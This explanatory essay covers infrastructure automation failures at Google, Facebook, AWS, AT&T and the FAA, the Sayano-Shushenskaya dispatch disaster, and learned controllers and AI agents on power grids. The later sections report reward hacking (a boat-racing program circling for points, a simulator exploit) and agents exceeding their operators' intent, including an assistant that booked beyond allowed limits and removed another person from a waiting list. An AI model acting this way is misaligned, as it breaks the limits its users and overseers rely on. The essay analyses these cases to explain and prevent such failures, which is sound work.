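### One site's maintenance at Google

On 2 June 2019, Google started maintenance at one location, and machines became unreachable in four of its cloud regions across the United States, Canada and Brazil. Google Cloud (2019) attributed the outage to two normally harmless settings and a software bug.

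For each maintenance event, Google's automation lists the programs running at the site and either moves them to other machines or stops them until the work ends. Google had labelled the programs that control the network as ones to stop. They ran in groups of machines that Google had marked as eligible for this rare type of maintenance, and some of those groups also controlled the network at other locations. The bug allowed the automation to stop several groups at once, even if they were at different locations.

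For several minutes the network ran normally without its control software, because Google had designed it to fail static. Then the routes between some of the locations disappeared, and the remaining links became congested. Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to share the congested network. They found the cause and halted the automation at 1:01 p.m., 76 minutes after the maintenance began. The control software had lost its configuration data when it stopped, so they also had to rebuild that data, and full service did not return until 4:10 p.m.

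In February 2017, an AWS storage team member following an established procedure entered one input to a command incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*. The Google failure began with a bug rather than a person choosing the wrong targets, but in both cases the software accepted a target list far larger than the task required.

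### The command that disconnected Facebook

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity on Facebook's backbone, the fibre network that links its data centres, took down every connection in it. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that it had an audit tool to catch such mistakes, but a bug kept the tool from blocking the command. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman had nothing to add, so outsiders do not know what the command was or how the bug let it through.

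A second automatic system then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites house name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. These sites use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce to the rest of the internet how to reach them. If a name server loses contact with the data centres, it withdraws its announcement. This rule is designed for a fault in one site's own connection, when another site can answer instead. Because the system could not distinguish such a fault from one in the backbone that all the sites shared, every site withdrew its announcement when the backbone went down. The name servers still worked, but no computer outside the company could find them.

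The loss of the name servers also broke many of the tools engineers normally used for repairs. Their out-of-band access, a separate emergency connection, was down too. Facebook sent staff to the data centres, where security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even from inside.

Power consumption at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restarting the services suddenly could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook brought the load back gradually, as it had practised in drills that took a data centre or an entire region offline, though it had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

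### Two programs and an outdated plan

The AWS failure in October 2025 began in software that keeps the address records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. It did not involve a bad command or a maintenance job. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* describes two programs, the Planner and the Enactor. The Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of the Enactor put the plans into effect. AWS runs the copies independently at separate sites so that updates continue if one fails.

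An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Address record |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then starts | | Plan 99 |
| Keeps retrying other records | Applies plan 110 to every record | Plan 110 |
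| Applies plan 100 | Starts deleting old plans | Plan 100 |
| | Deletes plan 100 | Empty |

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor wrote the record. This is called a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which processes act. The usual fix is to compare and write in one indivisible step, so that plan 100 can replace the current plan only if the current plan's number is below 100. Each Enactor worked as programmed. A single Enactor working through the plans in order could not have overwritten a newer one, but AWS had added the other copies for reliability.

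The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. Engineers restored the records by hand by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its record of which ones it controlled. When the database returned, the program tried to re-establish control of all of them, but the attempts timed out, which added more attempts to the queue. Engineers had to restrict new work and restart parts of the program.

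Later that morning, health checks began to fail on new machines that had not yet received their network settings. The automation removed healthy capacity, and at 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic removal. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

### The telephone network in January 1990

A fault in one machine can spread to others even when no single program controls them all. *All Circuits are Busy Now* reports that AT&T's long-distance network failed to connect more than 50 million calls over nine hours on 15 January 1990. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's official explanation.

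A switch in New York had a minor hardware fault and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. It notified the switches connected to it and began sending them calls again when it was ready. Each of those switches then updated its record of New York's status. A software flaw left the processor that kept this record vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged the processor's data, and it went out of service to restart. A duplicate processor took over, but another closely spaced pair of calls could put it out of service too. Other switches failed in the same way, and ordinary telephone traffic kept triggering new failures.

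AT&T had introduced the flaw in an update meant to let switches reach a backup signalling network more quickly. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990), drawing on the trade press, reports that AT&T loaded the update into all 114 switches in mid-December, about a month before the failure. Engineers stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages. The next day they returned the switches to the previous program.

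Similar failures hit Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic in June 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported that the US communications regulator then planned to ask telephone companies for safeguards to stop failures spreading between parts of a network.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

L3Harris, a defence contractor, has operated the FAA's telecommunications network since 2002. The network carries controllers' radio calls to antennas around the country and brings back radar data. L3Harris has been replacing the network's copper lines with fibre and installing devices that translate between the old and new parts. The devices come from Juniper, which is owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

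On 21 October 2026 an L3Harris technician tried to install a device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and gave up. He tried again on 13 November and again had difficulty. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about, which prevented the device from configuring itself properly. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the technician "ultimately forced it through" and that messages then flooded the network over a backup copper line.

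The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. A Juniper device installed about three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began flooding the network. MeriTalk reported that the FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

The flood amounted to only 200 to 250 attempts a second. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* pointed out that this would barely affect a modern network, but much of the FAA's equipment is older. *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the flood overwhelmed Cisco equipment from 2001, while his new routers kept running. Suppose an old router needs 5 milliseconds to process each attempt, so it can handle 200 a second. If 250 arrive each second, the queue grows by 50 every second and reaches 3,000 within a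 minute, and any radar data in the same queue arrives late or not at all.

Controllers at Indianapolis noticed the problem first. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic and at several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that the disruption at times affected primary and backup lines, though some frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. The FAA said they all landed safely.

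The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 p.m. and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since 11 September 2001. During the stop, L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites, which stabilised the network, and the FAA disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices as a precaution. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, disrupting travel for over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

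When asked at a briefing that evening, Duffy ruled out any contribution from SMART, an AI system the FAA had recently introduced. He said SMART only makes recommendations to controllers and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main computer systems they use to follow aircraft. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference or a cyberattack. Both statements came before anyone had established the cause. The FAA, L3Harris and HPE have since disagreed about much, but all say the failure was in network equipment and its configuration.

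### Disagreement over the cause

Bedford blames an improper configuration and a bad installation. L3Harris says its investigation found an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre, and it has asked a manufacturer to modify its software. HPE replies that its device did not fail and that it does not make the router that needs new software, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, adds that the device is not a router. He told Burke that multicasting, an unnecessary feature that sends one message to many recipients, was enabled on the device.

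Duffy's account to the Senate on 2 December supports HPE on one point. He said the equipment was sound, but L3Harris had configured and placed it so that messages circulated repeatedly. Such a loop can form when three routers in a triangle each pass every message on to the next. Without a limit on how many times a message can be forwarded, it never leaves the loop. If one new message entered the loop each second, 60 would be circulating after a minute.

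These explanations could all be technically correct. A device with an unneeded feature switched on may have sent messages that older routers handled badly, after a faulty fibre line pushed traffic on to the backup. Even if the device worked as configured, as HPE stated, the configuration may have been wrong, and L3Harris may have had no way of knowing that.

AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out at the hearing that 68 earlier installations had caused no trouble. L3Harris's explanation has to account for this. If the two types of router were incompatible in all conditions, the problem would probably have appeared sooner, so the faulty fibre line may have been needed to trigger it. But a forced installation in Arkansas cannot fully explain why a device in Texas, in place for three weeks, began flooding the network too. Either the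 two devices shared a bad setting, or the second reacted to the flood from the first.

The network's logs should help settle this, but the parties also dispute access to them. Duffy says L3Harris has not handed them over. L3Harris says FAA officials began reviewing them at its headquarters the day after the outage, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's work and the FAA's oversight of it.

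All the parties have interests at stake. HPE and L3Harris have contracts and reputations to protect, and Duffy, who at first blamed old equipment, is asking Congress for $50 billion to replace it. He has acknowledged that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. The agency had an earlier warning in September 2025, when an outage halted flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. The FAA said then that L3Harris had failed to ensure that backup systems worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

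### Which remedies would have worked

Network engineers have four main remedies for changes that go too far. The published accounts are detailed enough to judge roughly whether each would have prevented these failures:

| Failure | Staged rollout | Limit on change at once | Automatic rollback | Separate repair access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Would have reduced it | No | No | No |
| Google, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Faster repair |
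| Facebook, 2021 | Probably | Yes | Perhaps | Faster repair |
| AWS, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| FAA, 2026 | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |

In a staged rollout, engineers make a change on a few machines, check the result and then extend it. This works best when a fault shows immediately. Google would have seen trouble after stopping the control software at one location. At AT&T, 114 switches ran the flawed program for about 31 days, or some 3,500 switch-days, before it caused a failure. If that rate is typical, a trial on five switches for two weeks would have had about a 2 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. But if AT&T had updated only ten switches a week, more than half would still have been running the old program, without the flaw, on 15 January.

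The FAA's rollout was in effect staged. The agency had tested the router for a year, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, and L3Harris had put only about 2 per cent of a planned 3,600 into operation. Staging did not help because it limits how many machines can have a fault, and here two machines could flood the whole network.

Limiting how much may change at once restricts the damage a faulty change can do. Google decided that its cluster software would reject any request to stop programs at several locations, whatever its origin. Facebook's only such limit was its audit tool, so a single bug was enough to defeat the protection. At AWS, a rule against deleting the plan in use would have kept the address record from becoming empty. The FAA's old routers needed a cap on the messages they would accept from each neighbour. The cap should discard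 only the excess messages, unlike the limits at Optus, which closed the connections altogether.

Limits slow down urgent changes, such as a security fix that every router needs the same day. They also have to cover all programs combined. If ten programs may each take 10 per cent of a network out of service, together they can take out all of it without any one exceeding its limit.

With automatic rollback, a router saves its old configuration, applies the new one, and restores the old one after a set time, such as ten minutes, unless an engineer confirms the change. If the change cuts the router off, the confirmation cannot arrive, so the router restores the old configuration and reconnects. This might have reconnected Facebook, depending on what the command altered. In Arkansas it might have removed the new device's settings, but the Amarillo device was already three weeks old, and at AT&T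 any timer would have expired weeks before the failure. Google's control software had no saved configuration to restore. AWS's failure began when an old plan replaced a newer one. Rollback does this deliberately, so a rollback program must also check that nothing newer has arrived since the change it is undoing.

Separate access for repair can shorten a failure but not prevent one. It has to be independent of the main network, and Facebook's was not independent enough. The FAA's outage ended without a repair at either site because L3Harris could still block both from elsewhere. Better access for engineers may also give intruders another way in. Facebook concluded that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from what it hoped would be a rare event.

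## How dispatch software follows its objective and misses its purpose

Google's maintenance software worked from a list of programs to stop, so a bad list was enough to cause an outage. A dispatch program instead receives a goal, usually the lowest total cost, and a set of limits, and calculates the instructions itself. If an engineer leaves out a limit, the cheapest schedule may well break it. In August 2009 an automatic load-sharing system in Siberia repeatedly drove a damaged turbine through a range of output that its operating rules advised against. The turbine broke loose, and 75 people died.

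### The lowest cost within the limits

In its simplest form, the dispatch problem is to

minimise c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + cₙPₙ

subject to

P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ = D

Pᵢmin ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Pᵢmax for every generator i

−Fₗmax ≤ Fₗ ≤ Fₗmax for every line l

Pᵢ is the output of generator i in megawatts, cᵢ is its price per megawatt-hour, and D is the forecast demand. Pᵢmin and Pᵢmax are the lowest and highest outputs the generator can sustain. Fₗ is the power flowing along line l, which the program calculates from where power is generated and used, and Fₗmax is the most the line can carry. The minus sign covers flow in the opposite direction. Real programs also account for reserves, line losses and how fast each generator can change its output.

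When two generators with different prices are both running well inside their limits, and so are the lines, dispatch software can always save money by moving a megawatt of output from the more expensive generator to the cheaper one. It keeps doing so until it reaches a limit, so the cheapest schedule normally has at least one generator or line at its limit. If a limit was left out of the software, the software will exceed it as soon as doing so is cheaper, whereas a controller that holds a setpoint may run for years without coming near it.

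### A band the program does not know about

In a simple example, two generators must meet a demand of 50 MW. Unit A costs 20 per MWh and can produce up to 100 MW, but its manual forbids running it between 40 and 60 MW, where it vibrates. Unit B costs 50 per MWh and can run at any output. With the manual's rule, the cheapest option is to run A at 40 MW and B at 10 MW, which costs 800 + 500 = 1,300 an hour. An optimiser without the rule runs A at 50 MW, inside the forbidden range, because this costs only 1,000 an hour and so saves 300.

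| Demand | Cost per hour without the rule | Cost per hour with the rule | Saving from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 MW | 900 | 1,050 | 150 |
| 50 MW | 1,000 | 1,300 | 300 |
| 59 MW | 1,180 | 1,750 | 570 |
| 60 MW | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

An engineer can add the rule with a variable u that must be either 0 or 1:

60u ≤ P_A ≤ 40 + 60u

When u is 0, A must stay between 0 and 40 MW, and when u is 1, between 60 and 100 MW. Having many yes-or-no variables like u makes the problem much slower to solve, so programmers have a reason to leave out forbidden bands, such as the one between 40 and 60 MW, and rely on an operator to notice when output falls inside one.

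Even the complete rule restricts only where A may settle, not how often it may cross the vibrating band. Suppose demand alternates between 59 and 61 MW every five minutes. The program sets A to 40 MW when demand is 59 and to 61 MW when demand is 61. Every schedule obeys the manual, yet A passes through the band twelve times an hour, even though the manual's author presumably wrote the rule to spare the machine from vibration.

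A charge for each crossing would fix this. Keeping A at 40 MW when demand is 61 MW costs an extra 630 an hour, or 52.50 for five minutes. The cheaper schedule requires one crossing up and another down, so any charge above 26.25 per crossing makes it cheaper to keep A at 40 MW. However, someone has to estimate the cost of wear from each crossing, which is much harder to find than the price of fuel.

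### Area control error

The single error from which automatic generation control works is called the area control error (ACE). In North America the main part of the formula is

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B (Fₐ − Fₛ)

NIₐ is the actual net power flowing out of the operator's area, in megawatts, and NIₛ is the scheduled flow. Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency in hertz. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number that describes how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency. The formula multiplies B by 10 because it is given in megawatts per 0.1 Hz.

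Suppose an area should export 200 MW but exports only 150, the frequency is 49.98 Hz instead of 50, and B is −100. The first term is −50 and the second is 10 × (−100) × (−0.02) = 20, so the ACE is −50 − 20 = −70. The area is 70 MW short and must raise its output by that amount. If it had been exporting 220 MW at the same frequency, the ACE would have been 20 − 20 = 0. The shortage would then be in a neighbouring area, and the extra 20 MW would be output that local governors had already added in response.

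The program divides the correction among generators by fixed shares:

change in output of generator i = −αᵢ × ACE

The shares αᵢ add up to 1. A generator with a share of 0.5 would raise its output by 35 MW in the first case. The formulas contain only flows, frequencies and shares, so a cracked bolt on one machine has no effect on the result unless somebody lowers that machine's share.

### Sayano-Shushenskaya, August 2009

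The Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station on the Yenisei had ten 640 MW turbines, giving it more capacity than any other station in Russia. It shared the work of balancing the Siberian grid with a station at Bratsk. Bratsk normally did 80 per cent of the region's load regulation and Sayano-Shushenskaya 20 per cent, according to the Japan Electric Power Information Center's summary of the official investigation (2009). IAHR (2020), an international association of hydraulic engineers, describes Sayano-Shushenskaya as normally a base-load plant, one that runs at steady output, and as unsuited to controlling frequency.

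Three engineers, one of whom had left the Sayano-Shushenskaya plant two days before the accident, reconstructed the night from its logs for POWER. At 8:31 p.m. on 16 August, a fire at the Bratsk station cut its communication lines to the Siberian control centre, which could no longer use the station for regulation. The dispatcher ordered Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over. Staff there switched the plant's joint control system, which divides the required output among the turbines, into regulating mode, and most of the turbines began to follow the control centre's automatic signals.

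At 11:14 p.m. the dispatchers started Unit 2, which had been in reserve, and put it straight into regulating mode. The plant had taken the turbine out of service earlier that month because it was vibrating too much, but the dispatchers considered it the most reliable one because of its recent repairs.

These turbines run smoothly only within narrow ranges of output. With the reservoir as high as it was that night, the rules allowed up to 265 MW, recommended 570 to 640 MW, and classed the range between 265 and 570 MW as "not recommended". In that range, the water leaving the turbine forms a rotating vortex that shakes the whole machine. Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), based on a lecture by the turbine specialist Don Erpenbeck, compares passing through the roughest part to an earthquake. Operators of such turbines try to cross the range quickly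 and rarely.

The grid needed large and rapid changes in output. Water Power Magazine reports that the plant's total output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 MW during the night, and that Unit 2, as the lead unit, took the largest swings. In *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* (2021), Fedorov and Petrenya, two members of the official commission, count five passes through the restricted range between 11:14 p.m. and the accident, when the turbine failed during a sixth pass.

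At 8:13 a.m. the joint control system had set Unit 2's output to about 475 MW, within the restricted range, and the operators did not object. The bolts holding down the turbine's cover broke. Water under a head of 212 metres threw the cover and the spinning rotor into the turbine hall, where more than 100 people, most of them doing repairs, were working instead of the usual dozen or so. The flood short-circuited the other units, and output fell from 4,100 MW to zero. Only one turbine's inlet gates closed automatically. Five men with torches closed the remaining intakes by hand in the dark, finishing at 9:30.

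The plant could probably have met the grid's demands with far fewer crossings of the restricted range. Three turbines were running steadily. If each produced about 600 MW, the other six had to supply between 1,000 and 2,600 MW. With one of the six in the recommended range and five below 265 MW, they could deliver 570 to 1,965 MW. With three in each range, they could deliver 1,710 to 2,715 MW. Together, these two arrangements cover everything the six had to supply, and moving from one to the other takes only two crossings, neither of which had to involve Unit 2. This rough calculation ignores how quickly the load was changing, and running for hours at low output also damages these turbines, as Engineering New Zealand points out. Still, a load-sharing program that tried to avoid the restricted range would have had room to do so.

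### The bolts, the maintenance and the software

The software was controlling a turbine that was already damaged. In the bolts that investigators examined, fatigue cracks had grown through an average of about 65 per cent of the cross-section, which takes far longer than one night. Six bolts had intact threads, which suggests that their nuts had come off or had never been fitted. Vibration at Unit 2's bearing had risen fourfold since April and reached 840 micrometres, against a permitted maximum of 160, while no other turbine exceeded 200.

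The plant had installed a system in 2009 to monitor Unit 2's vibration, and it was working. But the plant had not formally accepted it for continuous use, so according to POWER, staff were not allowed to rely on its readings. Engineering New Zealand reports instead that operators switched off vibration alarms that kept sounding, but in both accounts the machine kept running despite the vibration.

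The Investigative Committee of Russia charged staff with negligently letting Unit 2 run with excessive vibration for a long period, including during the repairs early that year. A court convicted the plant's director, its chief engineer, two deputies and three employees of the equipment monitoring service. The regulator had held 24 people responsible in its report, including a former head of the national electricity company who had approved the plant for service in 2000.

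Five other turbines of the same type were also in regulating mode that night, and none of them broke its bolts before Unit 2 did. This is good evidence that regulation alone would not have destroyed Unit 2, but weaker evidence that regulation was harmless. Fedorov and Petrenya report 210 passes through restricted ranges under the joint control system, including six on the last night. Each pass added to the loads that crack bolts, so the software may have contributed to the fatigue that the prosecutors blamed on maintenance, though nobody has published a figure for its share.

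The final cause of the bolts' failure is also disputed. The official report mainly blames "multiple additional variable loads" on the turbine, but Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* objects that investigators never established where those loads came from. IAHR favours the explanation that the water column below the turbine separated, surging away and then slamming back. This can happen if the gates that admit water close too fast, and proponents suggest that engineers may have shortened the closing time so that the turbines could respond faster to the grid. Seismologists examined recordings from a nearby station and found no sign of such a blow, only small vibrations that began 2.7 seconds before the cover broke loose. The recordings count against the water-column explanation, but they do not show what caused the vibrations.

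The repairs dealt with the software's failure to account for vibration as well as with the bolts. According to Fedorov and Petrenya, the new turbines vibrate several times less and have a narrower restricted range. Vibration measurements now feed the plant's protection system through three redundant channels, which they describe as a first in hydropower. The system can therefore shut down a turbine that vibrates too much, regardless of grid demand. The inlet gates also close automatically if the power fails.

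### Thermostats in an energy emergency

The people closest to the machine at Sayano-Shushenskaya did not override the schedule, although they could have. In August 2022, people in Colorado tried to override a schedule that affected them and were unable to.

Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity company, runs a voluntary programme called AC Rewards. Customers let the company adjust their internet-connected thermostats on hot days, and it pays them a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year. They can usually reverse the adjustment. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that about 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours on Tuesday 30 August, when temperatures were above 90°F (32°C) and a power station in Pueblo had an unexpected outage. One of them, Tony Talarico, found his partner's thermostat set to 78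 or 79°F. Others reported temperatures at home of up to 88°F (31°C).

Xcel had the right to do this. Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022) quotes the company as saying that this was the first such use in the programme's six years, and that customers' right to override had exceptions. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice-president, told Denver7 that customers had chosen to take part and agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea the company could lock him out.

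By the measures used for the 20 MW battery, the action was authorised and unexpected. Whether it was unsafe depends on who was at home, since 88°F is unpleasant for most people and risky for some who are old or ill. The company made the decision and the software carried it out, so this differs from a program exceeding its limits. But customers' ability to reverse the adjustment had served as a limit, and the lock removed it when the adjustment mattered most. The company does not know which homes contain a baby or a sick person, and customers had supplied that information by reversing the adjustment.

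There was a case for removing the override. Suppose a higher setting saves an average of 1.5 kW per home. Then 22,000 homes save 33 MW, but if 40 per cent of them override the setting, the company saves only about 20 MW and may have to make up the rest by cutting off power to whole neighbourhoods, including their fans and refrigerators. The company could have kept most of the saving and still protected the hottest homes by releasing any thermostat that measured more than, say, 85°F indoors.

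The surprise was easier to avoid. In April 2022, after an evaluation of the programme, Xcel's local subsidiary, Public Service Company of Colorado, promised better communication about enrolment and "event awareness" in its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). Four months later, at least one household still did not know what its contract allowed. After six years without a lockout, customers had come to believe that they could always override, whatever the terms said. Xcel has continued to use the programme. A company notice announced its activation in another supply emergency, which the Colorado General Assembly's research staff date to August 2025.

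### Controllers that learn from a reward

An engineer can print out the limits in a conventional dispatch program and look for a missing one. This is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually adjusts itself to increase the reward. The finished controller is a large set of numbers, and its only limits are those it learned in training.

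A designer usually expresses a limit in the reward as a penalty. For units A and B, the reward for each hour might be

reward = −(cost of generation) − λ × (1 if A is in the forbidden band, otherwise 0)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 200 and demand at 50 MW, the controller runs A in the band because the saving of 300 exceeds the penalty. Raising λ to 400 keeps A out of the band at 50 MW, but the saving grows by 30 for each extra megawatt of demand and exceeds 400 above about 53.3 MW. The controller would therefore pass a test at 50 MW and still run A in the band on a busier evening. In this example, λ has to be at least 600. On a real grid with thousands of limits, no one can work out the right penalties by hand.

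Learned programs have exploited gaps between their objective and its purpose. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets reappeared, circled there without finishing the race, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The designers had assumed that players would earn points by progressing through the race, as most people do.

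Designers rarely let an untrained program experiment on a real grid, so they train it in a simulator, where flaws can have a similar effect. In an invented example, a simulator starts every day with a 10 MWh battery half full, regardless of how the previous day ended. A controller trained there will learn to sell everything before midnight, because the simulator then adds 5 MWh for free. At a price of 60 per MWh, that is worth 300 a day in simulation. On a real battery it works only once, and leaves the battery empty for the next morning's peak. This fault is easy to make because it is convenient to start each training run from the same state.

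Tests in the same simulator will not reveal the fault, and high scores can mislead in other ways. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If 99.9 per cent of them respect every limit, about 105 do not. Whether that is tolerable depends on how large the violations are and whether they are scattered or all fall on the hottest afternoons. A study of learned dispatch that gives only an average violation rate omits both facts. It also matters whether the rate was measured before or after a conventional safety filter corrected the controller's output.

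Operators use learned systems in closed loop where they can limit the consequences. Google announced in 2018 that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. A local conventional controller checked those settings, and staff could take back control at any time. Tesla's Autobidder software, which combines learned forecasts with conventional optimisation, trades the output of large batteries such as Hornsdale in South Australia. The market operator's dispatch program there still decides whether to accept each offer. For grid dispatch itself, the ERCOT and PJM papers describe only advice and experiments.

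### Many devices and one price

A price can coordinate devices that have no connection to one another. Suppose 200,000 electric cars are plugged into 7 kW chargers, all set by their owners to wait for a cheap tariff that starts at half past midnight. Demand then rises by 1,400 MW within about a second, as much as a large power station produces, though each charger has done what its owner wanted. If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by about 2.3 MW a second, which the grid's ordinary controls can follow. British rules have required such a delay in new home chargers since 2022.

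Batteries that react to a changing price could also swing back and forth, like the fifty island batteries that reacted to frequency. For example, a fleet might charge whenever the last published price was below 50 per MWh. Suppose the price is 45 when no batteries are charging, and each megawatt of charging raises it by 0.05. A fleet of 80 MW raises the price to 49 and keeps charging. A fleet of 400 MW raises it to 65, so every battery stops in the next interval, the price returns to 45, and they all start again. In this example, the swings begin once the fleet reaches 100 MW.

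The battery example is hypothetical. A real swing of this kind would need a large fleet of batteries following the same rule, and a delay in the price. The remedy is to include the batteries in the optimisation. If their owners bid to buy power at up to 50, the dispatch program can accept only 100 MW of charging, and the price settles at 50.

Operators have measured a related effect among ordinary power stations. Europe trades electricity in blocks of an hour or less, so many generators change their output together when a block ends. Demand changes smoothly, and the mismatch makes the grid frequency jump or dip for a few minutes around the hour. On the evening of 10 January 2019, the frequency fell to about 49.8 Hz across continental Europe. ENTSO-E traced the fall to one of these regular dips, made worse by a frozen reading of the flow between Germany and Austria, which put a false value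 into the area control error on the German side.

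## AI agents with access to infrastructure systems

A dispatch program can change only the quantities in its formulas, and an engineer can list them all. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools, starts from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "clear the overload on the northern line", and chooses its own steps. In 2026 agents went beyond what their operators intended on several live computer systems, including an Australian government portal. No public account appears to describe an agent causing a physical failure of a power, water or rail system in this way. That is more reassuring if many agents can reach such systems than if few can, but there seems to be no public count.

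### From an instruction to a series of actions

An AI agent runs in a loop. Software gives a language model an instruction and a description of each tool, and the model writes a request to use one, such as "set generator 4 to 80 MW". The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model produces a message that the task is finished or the number of steps reaches a limit.

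*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, a prototype with tools that adjust generators, cut off load, switch lines and control voltage in a computer model of a grid. To correct violations in the network, it proposes a change, applies it, recalculates the power flows and checks whether any violations remain, for up to 50 rounds. The same loop would act on real equipment if someone replaced the tool that edits the model with one that sends commands to a control centre.

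An agent that chooses from 20 actions at each step of a five-step task could follow any of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences. Engineers can read a script before they run it, but they cannot review all of an agent's possible sequences, so in practice they limit which tools it can use and what its account can access. Excess access therefore matters more for an agent than for a script. The router script in the earlier example could log in to every router in the country, but it normally logged in only to those on its list. An agent has no such list and may use any access its account has if this helps to complete the task.

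Instructions also leave many limits unstated. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that a person told his AI assistant to book a gym class. The assistant booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed someone else from a waiting list to move him up. He had presumably not thought to tell it to leave other people's bookings alone. A forgotten limit on an agent can concern anything its tools can do, rather than the single formula it would affect in a dispatch program.

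### What agents do in control rooms

Researchers propose agents for several control-room tasks. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, mentions querying the software that manages the grid, summarising alarms, working out a new dispatch and preparing a switching request. These tasks differ in how close they come to the equipment:

| Task | What the agent produces | What has to happen before equipment changes |
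|---|---|---|
| Summarise alarms | Text for the operator | The operator decides to act |
| Run a study | Results from a computer model | An engineer uses the results |
| Draft a switching request | A list of breakers and steps | Someone approves the list and carries it out |
| Redispatch | New setpoints for generators | Nothing, if the agent's account can send them |

An AI agent that only summarises alarms can still affect the grid through the operator who relies on it. A large fault can set off hundreds of alarms in a minute, so operators have good reason to want summaries. But if a summary leaves out the one alarm that matters, the operator may switch the wrong line.

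AI models answer questions about power networks much more accurately when they can use calculation tools. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered 43 per cent of 150 questions about local networks correctly from a written description alone, and 99 per cent when it could run a program that calculates power flows. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 41 to 99 per cent. Results like these give utilities a reason to connect models to their software, though a program that only calculates carries little risk. *PowerBench* (2026) finds that leading models do reasonably well on tasks about a single device but struggle with wider analysis, and that many failures occur after the agent has retrieved the evidence it needs.

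*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to help when a utility shuts down lines to avoid starting wildfires. The model proposes further lines to open, which redirects power and can relieve overloads elsewhere. Its developers want it to assist operators and work with existing analysis programs, not to replace them.

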